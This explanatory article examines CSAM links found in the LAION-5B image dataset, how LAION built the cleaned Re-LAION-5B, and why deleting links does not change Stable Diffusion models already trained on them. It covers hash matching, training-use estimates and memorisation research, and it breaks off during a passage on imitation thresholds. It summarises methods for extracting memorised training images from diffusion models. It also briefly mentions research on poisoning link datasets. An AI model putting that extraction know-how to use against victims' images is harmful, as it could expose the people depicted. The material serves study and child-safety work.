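# Whether deleting abuse images from a dataset removes their influence on image models already trained on it

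## How does an image in a dataset end up affecting a model?

LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published the list in 2022 so that researchers could train image models on it. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a publicly available program that generates pictures from written descriptions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. LAION took the dataset offline and, on 30 August 2024, announced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to known suspected CSAM (LAION, 2024).

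Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, but the dataset was not cleaned until 2024, after many people had copied the model and built on it. Whether the cleaning affected those models depends on whether a trained model still uses its dataset and, if not, where the effect of the training images is stored. The effect of certain images, called their *influence*, is the difference between a model trained with them and the same model trained without them.

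### What the dataset holds

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the list. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pulled out every image that had alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. Their software downloaded each image and ran it through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) so that a computer can measure how well they match. They discarded the poorly matching pairs, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving a little under 6 billion. The work was entirely automatic, since no team of people could check that many pictures.

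Each entry in the published dataset gives the web address of an image rather than the image itself, along with an identifying number, the caption, the height and width, the CLIP matching score, and two scores between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that the image is "not safe for work" and the likelihood that it has a watermark. The "not safe for work" detector flagged about 3% of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues left these in so that each user could decide what to keep. They tried to filter out illegal content, again using CLIP embeddings, but warned that automatic filters let harmful images through and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

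LAION-5B is a list of links, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the images first. David Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the developer downloads the list and then starts a process that collects every image from its original address. If LAION later deletes a link, or the website deletes the image, the developer still has the copy. Links in web data often stop working. About 30% of the addresses that Thiel's team checked in late 2023 were already dead, so a developer who downloaded the images earlier may well have received pictures that no later investigator could find.

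### One training step

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, step by step, from a grid of random numbers. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the training procedure that made such models work well. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) added compression and captions, both of which Stable Diffusion depends on.

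A training step begins with one picture and its caption. A network called an encoder, which the developers have trained beforehand, compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. (With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.) The training program then draws a random step number $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$, along with a grid of random noise of the same size as the latent, and mixes the two:

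$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $z$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number set in advance for each step, which shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ steps. On their schedule, the multipliers at step 500 work out to about 0.28 for the picture and 0.96 for the noise. By step 1000 the picture's multiplier is below 0.01, so almost none of it remains.

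The model receives the noisy mixture, the step number and the caption, and has to say what noise went in. Its error is the loss. Rombach and colleagues give it in one line, which in slightly shortened notation reads:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2 \,\right]$$

- $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program actually added, which it draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
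- $t$ is the step number and $z_t$ the noisy mixture at that step.
- $c$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers.
- $\epsilon_\theta(\ldots)$ is the model's guess at the noise. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model generates.
- $\|\ldots\|^2$ means: subtract the guess from the truth at every position in the grid, square each difference, and add them up.
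- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pictures, captions, noise draws and step numbers.

Learning to predict noise teaches a model about pictures, because a network can only separate the noise from the picture if it has some estimate of what the picture looks like. One image in LAION-5B has the caption "sun snow dog". At step 500 the dog is barely visible, and a network predicts the noise best if its weights already encode, in some form, that snow is pale and that dogs have a certain shape. Training on very many such examples builds up those regularities in the weights.

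The last part of the step changes the weights. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would increase the error, and then moves each weight slightly the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each update to the weights, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient. In practice, the program averages the gradients of a batch of pictures before each update, so a single picture contributes only a small part of the change. It processes abuse images in the same way as any other picture. The next batch then starts from the new weights. If one picture had been missing, the weights would have been slightly different, the next batch would have produced slightly different gradients, and so on to the end of the run.

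### Why the weights work without the dataset

Suppose a model has a single weight, and its only task is to output the one number with the smallest total squared error from its training data, which are 2, 4 and 9. Training sets the weight to the average, 5. Without the 9, the weight would have been 3, so the influence of the 9 is 2. Deleting the 9 from the list after training leaves the weight at 5. The weight does not contain a copy of the 9, and nobody who sees only the 5 can tell which numbers produced it.

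An image generator has far more weights, but its training data affects them in the same way. Each picture changes a great many weights, which are also changed by a great many other pictures. Ho and colleagues use the same weights at all thousand noise levels, and Rombach and colleagues credit this heavy sharing with letting diffusion models capture natural images without billions of parameters, whereas the English part of LAION-5B alone has 2.32 billion image-text pairs. The weights file has no separate entry for a given picture that could be deleted.

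An image model can reproduce a particular training image almost exactly, which is called memorisation. No single weight needs to hold the image, because many weights together can encode it. Memorisation is more likely when the image is repeated in the training data.

Generating an image requires only the model's trained weights, the user's caption and random numbers. In the procedure that Ho and colleagues give, the program starts with pure random noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in the current image, subtracts a scaled portion of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this from step $T$ down to step 1. In a latent diffusion model, a decoder then expands the result into a full-size picture. The program never opens a training image or looks up a link, so a person can run Stable Diffusion on a home computer with no internet connection and no copy of LAION-5B. For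 the same reason, editing LAION-5B does not change a model already trained on it, because the dataset affected the weights only during training.

### Checkpoints and derived models

Developers periodically save a model's weights to a file during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Thiel described checkpoints to Hendrix as snapshots of the moment when somebody decided to stop. Anyone who has the file can load it and continue training with their own pictures, which produces a derived model. At the end of 2023, Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

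A derived model starts from its parent's weights. If the parent's weights are $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ and further training moves them by $\Delta$, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{parent}} + \Delta$$

and whatever the parent's training images did to $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ is in the sum from the first step. The person who does the further training may never have seen LAION-5B or heard of it. Other kinds of derived model work in much the same way. Some people merge two checkpoints by taking a weighted average of their numbers, and the merged model then has a share of both histories. Others publish a small add-on file (a common type is the low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), which holds only the $\Delta$ and does nothing until a user loads it together with the parent.

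Images can also influence a model through later training. Schuhmann and colleagues took GLIDE, an image generator that OpenAI had already trained, and continued its training on LAION-5B data to test the dataset. The LAION images affected the resulting model but not the original GLIDE. Determining whether LAION-5B influenced a given model therefore requires knowing the training data of that model and of every earlier model it was built from. Thiel's worry about Stable Diffusion 1.5 was largely about influence passing from one model to another in this way, which is why he called on platforms to stop distributing models built on that version without safety measures.

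### The Stanford investigation

People suspected that LAION-5B contained abuse images before there was evidence. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), someone reported a troubling entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, in August 2022, and an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied seven months later that the link was dead. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, then found an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation and tipped off Thiel. Thiel's team began work in about September 2023 and published the results on 20 December as Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

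United States law barred the team from searching for such images by eye, so nobody at Stanford viewed any. They relied mostly on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Speed was also a constraint, because their main tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, accepted about five requests a second by default, as Thiel recalled to Hendrix. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would take about 37 years.

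So the team began with the entries most likely to match, chosen mainly by LAION's own "not safe for work" score, with help from captions. They sent the entries' web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared its perceptual fingerprint with those on the lists. This kind of fingerprint stays much the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts can legally view such material. The analysts confirmed each match, rejected it as a false alarm, or recorded that they could not judge the person's age.

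The team then used the CLIP embeddings to find the entries closest in subject matter to each confirmed match, and ran PhotoDNA on those. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the multilingual part of the dataset. The first pass found 27 matches. Their nearest neighbours gave 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of these. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared as many as eight times. A hit rate of 4.5% is very high for a dataset in which such images are extremely rare, so the neighbour search clearly worked. The 819 candidates no longer online were close to 30% of the total, in line with Thiel's figure for all the addresses he checked.

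Hash lists contain only images that somebody has already reported. To look for unknown material, the team ran the unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which estimates the probability that an image is CSAM, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. They also used a list of exact fingerprints from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material. An exact fingerprint fails to match if a single pixel differs. However, Thiel found fingerprints of this type already in the dataset's metadata, and these could be compared with the list even if the images were no longer online.

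The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Together these methods found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 had no outside confirmation, which the Canadian Centre provided "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Some of them may be false matches, since Thiel told Hendrix that a false match was unlikely in any one case but that there would be some.

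The count of 3,226 is about one in every 1.8 million entries in the dataset. The true number is very probably higher. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel's report calls the count a significant undercount because hash lists are incomplete, links die and the "unsafe" score misses some material. Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone probably add 30% or more, and that his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. Even five times 3,226 would be about one entry in 360,000.

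These are all counts of entries in LAION-5B, not of the abuse images used to train a particular model. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on subsets of the dataset. Thiel said that most of the CSAM his team found had a "not safe for work" score above 90%, so a developer who dropped high-scoring images would have dropped most of it. Some of that pattern must come from the search itself, which started with high-scoring entries. According to Thiel, the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad cross-section that included the high-scoring material, and version 2.0 introduced a filter. Stability AI, the company that funded Stable Diffusion's development, told The Register that it had trained its models on "a filtered subset", without saying whether the filter had caught the abuse images, and pointed out that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5. The Stanford announcement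 states as fact that the models were trained on CSAM. That is very likely true of version 1.5, given what Thiel says about its training data, but it is inferred from the dataset, and Thiel's team could not check it without access to LAION's original set of images.

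## What did the cleaned re-release of LAION-5B change?

LAION created Re-LAION-5B by deleting links from LAION-5B, without adding any. It deleted 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected abuse images, along with tens of millions of others. Developers who train on the new version will avoid the images on those lists, but the re-release did not change models that already existed in August 2024.

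### How LAION found the links

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023. It says it learned of the Stanford findings from Bloomberg one day before they were published, and complains that it could have acted much earlier if the researchers had told it first. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not been in touch with LAION. In a notice on 19 December, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. It deleted stored copies that it suspected of containing links to abuse images, and asked other users to delete or clean their own copies.

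LAION then had to find the abuse links among 5.85 billion entries without opening any of them. It could do this because it already had fingerprints of the images, which it had computed in early 2023 so that developers could tell whether the picture at a link had changed. A study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had examined how an attacker could "poison" a dataset of links by making such changes.

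These were exact fingerprints, short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file with a standard formula (MD5 or SHA-1). LAION only had to look for strings that appeared in both the dataset and a list of abuse images. This is far quicker than sending web addresses to PhotoDNA a few at a time, as the Stanford team did, and it can also match images whose links have since stopped working, provided they were still online in early 2023.

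The lists came from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, from the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down) and from Thiel. LAION reports the following matches:

| Source of the list | Date in 2024 | Fingerprints supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 22 February and 26 March | 2.2 million | 18 |
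| Canadian Centre | 20 March | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 24 April | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, 625 more than the 2,236 links LAION removed. LAION does not explain the difference, but some links probably matched more than one list. The Internet Watch Foundation contributed only 18 matches, so if overlap accounts for the whole difference, at least 607 links matched both the Canadian list and Thiel's. That much overlap is plausible because the Canadian Centre had checked many of the Stanford team's finds.

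Thiel supplied 3,114 fingerprints, but only 1,714 links matched them, so at least 1,400 of his fingerprints matched nothing. LAION gives no reason for this. Some websites may have re-saved their images after LAION fingerprinted them, so that the new files no longer matched LAION's fingerprints, but this is a guess.

LAION also removed some pictures that were not abuse images. Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links to photos that might reveal children's identities. LAION could confirm private information in only some of these, but removed every link that matched. Human Rights Watch (2024), which had found photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, checked the new release and confirmed that those photos were gone.

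### The two versions

LAION published two versions of the new dataset, and neither contains the 2,236 links. The versions differ in how much other material LAION removed. It chose what to remove mainly by the "not safe for work" score that every entry already had.

For Re-LAION-5B-research, LAION deleted entries that scored above 0.95 and whose text contained suspicious keywords, using recommendations from child protection organisations. By its own account, this removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original. For Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, it deleted entries that scored above 0.45, which brought the total removed to about 176 million, or 3%. LAION chose 0.45 after looking at samples from earlier copies of the dataset and judging that it would remove most of the sexual material.

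These figures do not fully account for the size of the new dataset. LAION says the research version has 5,526,641,167 pairs of images and captions, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, but it describes removing only 65 million. The row counts on LAION's Hugging Face page add up to about 5.52 billion, so the smaller total is not a misprint. The missing 255 million or so do not affect the number of abuse links, but LAION's account of its changes is evidently incomplete.

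Thiel had told Hendrix that anyone who wanted to keep using the dataset would have to do something "more drastic" than delete a few thousand addresses, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children. Neither version goes that far. The research-safe version removes much of the explicit material, but LAION describes no general removal of children's photos from either version.

### Hiding the deletions

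Deleting the abuse links carried a risk because many people still had the original LAION-5B. If the new version had differed only by 2,236 deletions, anyone with both could have compared them to get a list of web addresses for abuse images, some of them still online. Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun his project thinking the answer was to find and remove the images. He then realised that the sites hosting such datasets record every change, and that this record would list exactly the addresses he wanted to remove. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another dataset of web images, contains the same warning about re-uploading a cleaned dataset.

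LAION removed the abuse links together with millions of others so that comparing versions of the dataset would not reveal which links were to abuse images. Comparing the original with the research version yields at least 65 million removed entries, of which about one in 29,000 matched an abuse list. For the research-safe version, the ratio is about one in 79,000. LAION therefore considers the comparison safe to use. The only protection is the number of other links removed, so it is weaker than if nobody had published the abuse links, but LAION could not undo their publication.

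Organisations can use the same comparison, called a diff, to clean the copies they already have without downloading the whole new dataset. They look for entries in their copy that are missing from Re-LAION-5B, then delete those entries and any images they downloaded from them. This removes the abuse images along with everything else that Re-LAION-5B left out, so nobody has to identify or view them. The method also works on smaller datasets built from LAION-5B.

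Developers who download the images for the first time can also use LAION's early-2023 fingerprints. They can discard any file that no longer matches its fingerprint, which keeps out new, unchecked pictures that have appeared at old addresses.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners in July 2024, and says the figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. It argues that many of the matched links must have been dead, because child protection organisations work to get known images taken down. It estimates that 1,228 were dead by subtracting from 2,236 the 1,008 instances that outside bodies had validated for the Stanford team.

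That subtraction is doubtful. The Stanford team examined about 32 million of the 5.85 billion entries, so a link that was not among the 1,008 may have been live but unchecked, or checked but never validated. More importantly, dead links don't justify lowering the figure when estimating what a model learned, because developers may have downloaded the images before they went offline.

There are also several reasons to think LAION's matching missed images. *Who's in and who's out?* points out that the absence of a match does not show whether unknown material is present. Unlike Thiel's team, LAION based its count on lists alone, and it may not have had all of them. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, started by mattmdjaga, a LAION member said he did not believe LAION had access to all the hashes held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited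 Children (NCMEC). Some of those hashes probably reached LAION indirectly, since Thiel's team had used an NCMEC list.

Exact fingerprints also miss resized or otherwise altered copies, which PhotoDNA usually recognises. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, and the Stanford team found some abuse images several times. LAION could easily have removed one copy of an image and missed another.

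Other images disappeared before LAION computed its fingerprints. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION links tested were already dead. Abuse images probably disappear faster than most, as Thiel told Hendrix, because people are trying to get them removed.

The Stanford team had already found 3,226 suspected instances, nearly a thousand more than LAION's supposed maximum. LAION compares its own figure only with the 1,008 that outside bodies had validated. Some of the remaining 2,218 may have been false matches, but LAION's maximum would be right only if nearly half of them were, which would be surprising.

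Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team had found, but he did not say which of his figures he was multiplying, which makes his guess harder to compare with LAION's count. If he meant the 1,008 validated instances, his range is about 2,000 to 5,000, and LAION's count of 2,236 falls near the bottom of it. If he meant the 3,226 suspected ones, the range is about 6,500 to 16,000. His guess covered all the abuse images in the dataset, including those that nobody had reported and those that had gone offline, while LAION counted only exact matches with existing lists. LAION's count is therefore better treated as a minimum, allowing for some errors in the lists, and the original dataset probably had at least several thousand such links.

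But the new dataset may be cleaner than this suggests. When LAION deleted tens of millions of entries with high "not safe for work" scores, it probably removed many abuse images that its fingerprints had missed, though it can't count them. Some will have remained, because neither the lists nor the scores catch everything. LAION claims only that the new version has no links to suspected CSAM that its partners knew of by July 2024.

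### Old copies, new models and existing models

New projects are already using Re-LAION-5B. The Re-LAION-Caption 19M project, for example, built a training set of about 19 million images from it and gave them more orderly captions, so a model trained on that set starts from data that LAION has cleaned. LAION releases Re-LAION-5B for research only, requires users to state their affiliation, and strongly advises against using it to make commercial products.

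The release also gave hosting platforms a replacement for the original. Hugging Face blocked access to a copy that another user had uploaded, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the cleaned version. LAION has no such control over copies on private computers. It "strongly" urges laboratories still using the old dataset to switch, but it cannot make them switch or find out which ones have.

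The re-release changed nothing for models already trained on LAION-5B. LAION's announcement gives detailed advice to people who hold the data, but it does not tell developers to retrain, withdraw or even label the models they had made from it. *Who's in and who's out?* states explicitly that removing images from the dataset it audited would not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. In December 2023, when LAION-5B was already offline, Thiel told Hendrix he thought restricting access to the data made some sense, but that most of the harm was in the models and he knew of no platform that had removed any.

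The re-release can make an older model look cleaner than it is. LAION's Hugging Face page for the research-safe version lists idefics-80b-instruct among the models "trained or fine-tuned on" it, but Hugging Face released that model in 2023, a year before the cleaned dataset existed. The entry apparently came from the original dataset's page, and readers could conclude that the model was never trained on the deleted images.

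### Screening before training

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child safety organisation while building the dataset. An image that a developer removes before training has no influence on the model.

Amazon has done this kind of screening on a similar scale. It scans public web data for known CSAM before using it to train its large, general-purpose "foundation" models. In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reported that Amazon had filed most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025. The whole industry had filed 67,000 such reports the year before.

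Nearly all of Amazon's reports turned out to be mistaken, according to the company's own figures. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April, Amazon (2026) said that it had removed 1,098,047 items before training, but that human reviewers later judged 99.6% of them to be false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. Amazon says it had scanned "billions" of items, so the confirmed images were extremely rare, much as they were in LAION-5B.

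Amazon accepted the false positives deliberately, telling Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" so as not to miss anything. Perceptual matching measures how similar two fingerprints are, so someone has to decide how much similarity counts as a match. A loose threshold catches more altered copies of abuse images but also flags many innocent pictures. LAION's exact matching produced few false alarms but could not catch altered copies. For training purposes, the loose threshold is clearly better, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions makes little difference to a model.

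It was a bad basis for reports to NCMEC, though. Fallon McNulty, who runs the organisation's tipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because they had almost no information about where the images came from. NCMEC told the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its fingerprint. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that the press and lawmakers had spent months treating 380,000 of these reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images, when none of them concerned AI-generated material. Amazon could have avoided most of this by deleting every possible match and reporting only those that a human reviewer had confirmed. It has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them.

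Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they also scan their training data and have reported suspected CSAM from it. Meta and Anthropic said they search theirs too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. Outsiders cannot check these claims the way Thiel's team checked LAION-5B, because the companies do not publish their datasets.

Screening depends on the same incomplete lists that LAION used. Child protection organisations continually add new image fingerprints to them, so a dataset that passes one check may fail a later one. A developer can then delete the newly recognised images, but any model trained on the dataset in the meantime has already learned from them.

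## How much influence could a few thousand images have had?

Investigators found abuse images in roughly one in two million entries of LAION-5B. Even so few images could have influenced a model trained on the dataset, because Stable Diffusion can learn a particular person's face from a few hundred photographs among two billion. How much influence a small set of images has depends on how often the model trained on them and which property of the model is measured.

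### Influence as a comparison between two models

Influence compares the model that exists with one that nobody trained. Written out, the influence of a set of images $S$ on a measurement $m$ is

$$I_m(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[m(A(D))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[m(A(D \setminus S))\right]$$

- $D$ is the whole training set, and $D \setminus S$ is the training set without the images in $S$.
- $A$ is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model.
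- $m$ is any measurement that gives a number for a finished model.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that chance decides during training, such as the starting weights, the order of the pictures and the noise.

In the earlier example with one weight and the numbers 2, 4 and 9, chance played no part, so the influence of the 9 was 5 minus 3. The averages matter for an image generator because two training runs on identical data give different models if their random numbers differ. Comparing one model trained with the images to one trained without them would therefore mix the influence of the images with the effect of the random numbers.

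The choice of $m$ matters even more. If $m$ is the value of one weight, almost any training picture has some influence, but the change may make no visible difference to what the model generates.

Alternatively, $m$ could be how closely one training image resembles its nearest match among, for example, a thousand generated images. This is the measurement that matters to a person who appears in the image. A set of images can have a large influence on this measurement only if the model memorises them or learns what their subjects look like.

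Finally, $m$ could be the ability to produce a category of image, such as dogs in snow. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) expresses this ability as a number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. A model that produces a dog in snow one time in ten needs 29 attempts to reach a 95% chance. If leaving out some photographs lowered the rate to one in twenty, it would need 59. Those photographs would then clearly influence the model's ability to produce the category, even if it could not reproduce any of them. A model can also reproduce one much-repeated photograph without being any better at the category in general.

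### How often training used an average image

The published training schedule for Stable Diffusion 1.5 allows a rough estimate of how often training used each image. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, a mirror of the original page, lists four training stages, each on a different selection from LAION-5B. It gives a batch size of 2,048, meaning that each update of the model's weights used 2,048 images. Multiplying the number of updates in a stage by 2,048 and dividing by the number of images in its selection gives the average number of uses per image.

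| Stage | Steps | Images in the selection | Average uses per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| English subset, at low resolution | 237,000 | 2.32 billion | 0.21 |
| High-resolution images | 194,000 | 170 million | 2.3 |
| "Improved aesthetics" | 515,000 | about 160 million | 6.6 |
| "Aesthetics v2 5+" | 595,000 | about 160 million | 7.6 |

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, the developers' overview page, gives the same figures for the first three stages. Neither page gives the size of the last two selections. The figure of 160 million comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), a study of version 1.4. That version finished its training on the same selection as version 1.5. Using the figure for the third stage as well is an assumption. If either selection was larger, training used each of its images proportionally less often.

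How often an image was used varied widely around these averages. The first stage ended after about a fifth of one pass through the English subset, so an image that appeared only there had about a one in five chance of being used at all. An image that was in all four selections was used about 17 times. The developers chose images for the third selection by size, low probability of a watermark, and an "aesthetics" score, which is a program's estimate of how attractive people would find the picture. How much an abuse image could affect the model therefore depended heavily on whether it passed filters unrelated to abuse.

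In 2024, LAION found that the English subset had 459 matches with the Canadian Centre's list, 10 with the Internet Watch Foundation's and 788 with Thiel's. The total of 1,257 counts some links more than once because they matched more than one list, so the number of distinct links is between 788 and 1,257. If the lists overlapped as much in the English subset as in the whole dataset, there were about 980.

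With 980 images, the first stage would have used about 205 of them, once each. Nobody outside the companies knows how many passed the filters for the later stages. If abuse images passed at the same rate as other images, about 70 of them reached the last two selections, where training used each about 14 times. The high-resolution selection drew on all of LAION-5B, not just the English part, and on the same assumption it held about 65 of LAION's 2,236 matches. In total, training would have used abuse images about 1,300 times in a run that used 3.16 billion pictures, or once in every 2.4 million.

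LAION's count is probably too low, for the reasons given earlier. Multiplying it by five, the top of Thiel's range, still gives only one use in about 480,000. The assumption about the filters is less certain. Abuse images may often be small or poor photographs, in which case few would have passed the first stage, but this is a guess.

### Why a listed image may never have reached the model

The calculation assumes that the developers had every listed image and used the selections as described. In practice, a website might have deleted an image before the developers downloaded it, the developers might have removed it themselves, or the first stage might have ended before the program reached it.

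Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). It told The Register something similar. The company also said its own platforms had filters to intercept unsafe requests and pictures, but those filters act on what users type and see, so they don't affect what the model learned.

The claim about training data would matter a great deal if it referred to sexual content, because the known abuse images were concentrated at the highest "not safe for work" scores. LAION says the overwhelming majority of its matches scored above 0.99, and Thiel sent LAION separate fingerprints for 92 images that scored below 0.95.

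However, the model card for version 1.5 mentions no filter for sexual content. It lists size, attractiveness and watermarks as the selection criteria, and warns that the training data "contains adult material". This fits what Thiel told Hendrix about the first models. Selecting images by size and attractiveness is a form of filtering, so Stability AI's statement that the data was "filtered" may well be true even if nobody screened it for abuse. Version 1.5 was most likely trained on some abuse images, perhaps one or two hundred distinct ones from the known lists and an unknown number of others.

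Nobody can repeat the calculation for newer models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, a 2026 audit of LAION's aesthetics predictor, notes that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data. In its card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, Stability AI says only that it used a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

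### Memorisation and repeated images

A model would harm a person in an abuse image most directly by reproducing the image. Nasr and colleagues tested how often Stable Diffusion reproduces ordinary pictures from its training set. They expected repeated images to be the easiest to recover, so they took the captions of the 350,000 training examples with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they treated the result as a possible copy, since a model usually produces something different each time when it isn't copying. They then compared these candidates with the real training images.

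Researchers found 94 images that met a strict numerical test of similarity, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the examples they tried, and they had chosen the most promising ones. More than half of the recovered images were photographs of a recognisable person.

Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. Nasr and colleagues caution that this is partly because of which images they looked for. They also tried to recover the 10,000 images least like the rest of the training set, and recovered none. The same approach worked better on Imagen, a larger Google model trained for longer on a smaller dataset. There it recovered 23 of the 1,000 most repeated images and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, which each appeared only once in the training data. A model can therefore memorise an image that isn't repeated, though repetition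 seems to have been close to necessary in Stable Diffusion.

The Stanford team found up to eight copies of some abuse images in one segment of the dataset. If all eight copies of an image had reached the last two training stages of version 1.5, training would have used that image about 110 times. By the same calculation, an ordinary image with 100 copies was used about 950 times in training version 1.4, the model that Nasr and colleagues tested. Stable Diffusion therefore probably cannot reproduce most of the abuse images it was trained on. It might be able to reproduce a few, because nobody has published a count of copies across the whole dataset and because the last stage of version 1.5 lasted more than twice as long as that of version 1.4. The developers took no additional steps to remove duplicates, and they acknowledge some memorisation of repeated images in their model card.

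Later research has found that copying depends on more than repetition. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) review work by Somepalli and colleagues, who found that captions matter about as much as repetition. Text-to-image models copied their training images often, and much more than models without captions did. Sharma and Martiniani also cite Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that memorisation begins only after an amount of training roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. Both results suggest that a rare image with an ordinary caption, in a dataset of hundreds of millions, is unlikely to be memorised.

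Sharma and Martiniani's own experiments give a reason for caution. They recovered memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using any captions or looking at the training data. The images included stock photographs, brand watermarks and two furnished rooms that online shops use as a background for selling pictures. Ordinary use of the model rarely produces some of these images, so a failure to find a copy by ordinary generation doesn't prove that the model has not memorised it. But the examples they traced were again images that many websites had repeated, and nothing in their results suggests that Stable Diffusion has memorised a large number of rare pictures. (Whether a memorised image makes the model itself an illegal copy is a separate, legal question.)

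### How many images it takes to learn a subject

A model can learn what somebody looks like without memorising any photograph of them. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates recognisable pictures of Barack Obama, but the one Nasr and colleagues examined was not close to any single training image. A model that could do this with an abuse victim's face would be harmful to the victim even if it never reproduced a photograph of them.

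In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images this kind of learning takes. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles, and estimated how many images of each were in the training data. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each and used a recognition program to measure how closely these resembled the real images. Finally, they ranked the names by their number of training images and looked for the point where the resemblance suddenly increased, which they call the imitation threshold.

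| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

People's judgements broadly supported the measurements. When 15 participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time.

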